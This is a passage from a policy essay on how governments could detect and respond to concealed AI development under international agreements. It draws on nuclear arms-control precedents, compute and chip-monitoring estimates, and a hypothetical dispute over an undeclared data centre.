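Any judgement about what would work against hidden AI capabilities is an inference from the weapons cases and from research on verifying AI agreements. Five responses helped somewhat in the weapons cases: confronting the other side in private, showing it what the accuser already knows, accepting a partial admission as a first step, limiting present activity before resolving questions about past activity, and combining pressure with a limited assurance. Each depends on conditions that are only partly present for AI.

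### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses of each one from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on it. Inspectors have to look more closely if the uses look alike, and a close look at a widely used technology exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Where both conditions hold, they find a "dead zone" in which states have almost never agreed on arms control.

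Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial nuclear secrets, but they raised no wider military worry. Anti-satellite weapons are also hard to tell apart from civilian technology, and inspecting them can reveal more about a country's other forces. American officials in the 1980s thought a ban would need on-site inspection, but they would not accept the security risks, and the talks failed.

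Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their argument is strongest against rules on military uses, since only the inner workings of a system might show what it is for. A limit on the size of training runs avoids this problem because it covers civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors need only measure how much computing a run uses. But the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe remains, since a data centre may hold both commercial and military secrets.

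A government would also find it hard to prove that it had given up an AI system, because such systems are "trivially copyable" (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). A false declaration may be an honest mistake, by a developer or by a government whose companies have not told it everything.

### Confronting in private

The United States could settle matters quietly with Taiwan because Taiwan depended on it for defence. The United States and China have much less leverage over each other, so the success of a private complaint between them would depend more on what both want from the agreement.

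Which response would work depends largely on who broke the rules. Scher distinguishes covert state projects, established developers that generally obey the law, and rogue researchers with few resources. If a company hid a training run from its own government, the government may first learn of it from a private complaint, and has some reason to help. If the government ordered the concealment, it mainly learns from the complaint how much the accuser has found out.

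A private warning is more dangerous with AI than with a reactor, because a developer can copy a model's weights to another site and delete the logs overnight, while a reactor can't be moved that quickly. The first private message should therefore ask the other side to preserve its records and leave its equipment in place, with a deadline of a few days.

Hidden AI capabilities also leave leaders the room for denial that Pauly values in nuclear cases. A leader can open a data centre to inspectors, or shut it down, while maintaining that it served only commercial customers.

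A government dealing with a developer under its own laws is in a stronger position, because it may be able to demand documents and question staff. It also has less reason to keep the matter quiet for long, since other developers' models may have the same fault and customers may be at risk. In such cases, private handling probably makes sense only until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Showing what the accuser already knows

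Iraq and Libya made most of their admissions after seeing evidence. Presenting evidence can work even better for AI when outsiders can use the model, because an accuser can demonstrate the undeclared capability and the developer can repeat the test. A developer that was hiding the capability can then no longer deny it, and one that had missed it learns that it exists. But demonstrating a new method of breaking into computers also teaches it to the other side.

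Evidence about a secret data centre is often safe to share because so many people know about it. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and employees in finance and procurement. An accuser with several sources can show satellite pictures without revealing the engineer who confirmed them.

The approach suits hidden buildings and training runs better than withheld test results. Perhaps a dozen people have seen a given result, so presenting it as evidence may identify the informant. An accuser that doesn't present the result has only an allegation about a model it cannot examine.

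### Accepting a partial admission

Inspectors in South Africa didn't need an explanation of the country's motives because they could measure its uranium. Similarly, a party that accuses another of hiding AI capabilities can wait to learn what a data centre is for if it can count the chips and check the electricity records.

Negotiators cannot be as patient about missing AI models as about missing nerve agent. A government that keeps 1% of its nerve agent has only 1% of its old arsenal, but with one copy of a model it still has the whole model. It would need chips to run that model at scale, so monitoring chips is a better safeguard than a promise that every copy is gone.

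Some research also uses too few chips to trace. Scher reports an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. If negotiators demanded a complete history of such research, nobody could check the answer.

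An honest mistake is easier to recognise if developers declare tests instead of abilities. A developer can state which tests it ran, on which version of the model, with what results, and what it did not test. If someone later discovers an undeclared ability, either the developer misreported a test or nobody had run the right one. Other countries could check the results through the secure testing that Scher and Thiergart describe.

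Accusers can also ask more people to vouch that an admission is complete. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations periodically submit statements in which five or more employees from different divisions attest that no forbidden research is active or planned. A loyal group could still lie, but a half-truth would be harder to organise.

### Limiting present activity before settling the past

Diplomacy is slow compared with AI. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at about four months for the length of task that leading systems complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. If that pace continues, a dispute of m months multiplies the length by

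2^(m/4)

Over a one-year dispute, the length of tasks AI systems can handle would double three times, for example from two hours to 16. Libya's nine months of bargaining in 2003 would allow nearly fivefold growth, and the 20 months between the demand for special inspections in North Korea and the Agreed Framework would allow 32-fold growth. The trend may not last, and a system that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Even so, negotiators could learn little about the newest model from evidence of what a model could do a year earlier.

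The computing needed to train a model to a given level is also falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²⁴ in two years. A hidden data centre too small to matter when a dispute began could matter before the dispute ended.

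The speed of AI progress favours limiting present activity first. A model hidden a year ago may be three doublings behind the best current ones, unless the secret project has continued, so stopping the project matters more than establishing when it began. But if both sides freeze their work, the old model keeps its value for longer, and accounting for the past becomes more urgent. The Agreed Framework's open-ended delay would therefore be a poor precedent for AI. A freeze should come within days, with fixed dates for the remaining steps.

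Switching off a data centre is the simplest freeze, but the most expensive. Scher and Thiergart describe a milder one, which divides the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still run models to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read code, so the owner could keep most of its business and secrets during a dispute. The limit could fail if developers find ways to train models over slow connections.

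### Pairing pressure with a limited assurance

The United States may have difficulty using access to advanced chips to pressure China, because it already restricts that access and would probably keep many of the restrictions even if China corrected a breach. In the earlier formula, (r − a)P > C, this means that a, the chance of punishment after conceding, is high, which makes the condition harder to meet.

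A smaller penalty tied to one demand may work better. Suppose the target would lose 30 by complying and has an 80% chance of being punished if it defies the demand. Under broad chip restrictions it would lose 100, but it sees a 60% chance that they will stay even if it complies. It therefore expects to lose 80 by defying and 90 by complying, so the threat fails. Now suppose the accuser instead withholds one batch of export licences, worth 60, and promises to release it once inspectors have visited the site. If the target sees a 20% chance that the accuser will break this promise, it expects to lose 48 by defying and 42 by complying, so the threat succeeds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an accuser might prefer the milder threat.

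The target also needs assurance that the inspection won't expose its secrets, because a stolen model cannot be returned the way chip sales can be restored after a mistake. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a facility where they monitor training. Baker and colleagues suggest tests that at first reveal only whether the party has complied, with more detail if the result is unclear. These limits leave the accuser with less evidence, but without them a government with valuable secrets may reasonably refuse access even if it has complied.

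### Existing proposals for answering a breach

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in steps. Verifiers would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or staff in more depth, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could require the party to switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. Enforcers could also impose part of a penalty before they were certain of a violation, to discourage a party from committing many doubtful violations that add up to a serious one. This gradual approach suits AI well because early evidence will often have an innocent explanation. However, an honest party could be harmed by these measures only because verifiers or enforcers were uncertain.

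The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A government that discovered a forbidden run on its territory would have to report and halt it, although the draft promises no lighter penalty for doing so. If another government raised a concern, the procedure would be:

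| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The accused government acknowledges the concern. | 36 hours | The accused government |
| It explains itself. | 5 days | The accused government |
| Inspectors enter the suspected site. | 24 hours after the call for an inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| The Council requires more monitoring, takes away chips or calls for sanctions. | None fixed | The Executive Council, by consensus |
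| A government resorts to sabotage, seizure or military force. | None fixed | Any member, with a Council review afterwards |

The deadlines suit the speed of AI, but the voting rule is a serious weakness. The Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, yet the other could still use force without the Council's approval. The draft therefore makes inspection, the mildest way to settle a suspicion, harder to use than force, the most dangerous. Even a strong right of inspection may go unused. Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

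The provisions on force include a form of coercive assurance. A government that attacks must publicly state its target and the conditions for stopping, and must promise to stop once the other side meets them. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. Iraq and Libya never had an assurance that explicit. But each government would judge for itself whether it had "credible evidence", and the case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows how wrong such a judgement can be.

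Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider the objection that, because the chips would still exist, a country could openly break the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could react. They reply that strong verification and the will to enforce it should be enough. Destroying the chips and the factories might force a violator to rebuild for a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and propose starting with confidence-building measures.

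In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that promises of restraint would hold. They argue that militaries want the same dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid, and that governments will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

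*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It adds that deterrence through sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides down. But if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

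One advantage of threatening sabotage after a discovery is that the accuser needs neither an admission nor a treaty. The threat works best against an unfinished training run, since destroying a data centre leaves copies of a finished model elsewhere intact. It could also discourage honest declarations, because an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Iran makes the same complaint about inspection data.

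Vaynman and Volpe suggest the more modest course of regulating what states do with technologies that nobody can inspect. An agreement might forbid AI attacks on hospitals, for example, without limiting any model. They concede that governments could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack that shuts down a few computers, but a late response would be useless against the loss of control that worries supporters of the draft agreement.

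### A hypothetical case: the undeclared data centre

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each say they have declared all their large data centres and their largest training run of the past year. B declared a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A's satellites then find an undeclared data centre in B, and an engineer there tells A's intelligence service that the centre holds the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips.

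A should first work out how much computation the site could have done. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, and ignoring any loss from connecting more chips, the site could perform about 6.25 × 10²⁴ operations a week. It would need eight weeks to match B's declared run, so the date it started work matters more than its size.

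A must then choose whom to tell. Let full access to the site be worth 100, and suppose that a public accusation has a 30% chance of winning it. If A tries a private approach for ten days and fails, it can still go public with the same chance, but it loses 20 because B has had time to remove evidence. With q as the chance that the private approach succeeds, going private first is better when

100q + (1 − q)(30 − 20) > 30

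so q must exceed about 22%. If A believes that a dangerous training run is under way and the delay would cost 60, q must exceed about 46%. Signs that B is removing equipment would be a reason to go public at once.

In the private route, A shows B's officials the satellite pictures but does not mention the engineer. It asks B to keep the logs, leave the chips in place and reply within five days. It promises not to publish if inspectors can enter, and it holds back one batch of chip licences until the inspectors are in.

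B replies with a partial admission. It says a company built the site to serve customers and registered it late, but denies that anyone trained a model there. All of this may be true, and B's government may have learned of the site from A.

A should accept the reply as a first step if B lets inspectors count the chips and read the electricity records, and slows the connections between the chips in the meantime. If the records show five weeks of operation, the site alone could not have exceeded the declared run, so A can treat the case as a late registration and release the licences. If the records show 20 weeks, the site could have performed 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the declared figure. A then needs evidence of what the chips were doing, perhaps from rerunning some of the recorded work in a facility both sides trust.

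If B refuses even to allow the count, A should take its evidence to other governments and then publish it. If B instead admits to a secret training run and says it has deleted the model, A should plan as though a copy survives. A can ask to test the model before B deletes its declared copies, and insist on monitoring the chips that could run it. The licences should depend on those steps, since B could never prove that no copy exists.

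In the public route, A publishes the pictures on the first day. Other governments can examine them, suppliers may stop selling to the company, and more of its staff may come forward. B's foreign ministry says the accusation is fabricated. A week later, after journalists photograph the building, B admits that the site exists but says it is used only to serve customers.

This is the same partial admission as before, but B will find it harder to admit more because its leaders have already denied everything in public. A's legislators may also be calling for sanctions on B's whole AI industry, which would make any promise to lift penalties less believable. A should demand only the chip count and the electricity records, and say publicly which penalty it will lift once it gets them.

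If B offers access in exchange for ending the public argument, A should agree once B has secured the logs and slowed the connections. A should return to public pressure if B misses the inspection date. If the records show that the company also hid the site from B's own officials, A should let B blame the company, provided the inspectors can question its staff.
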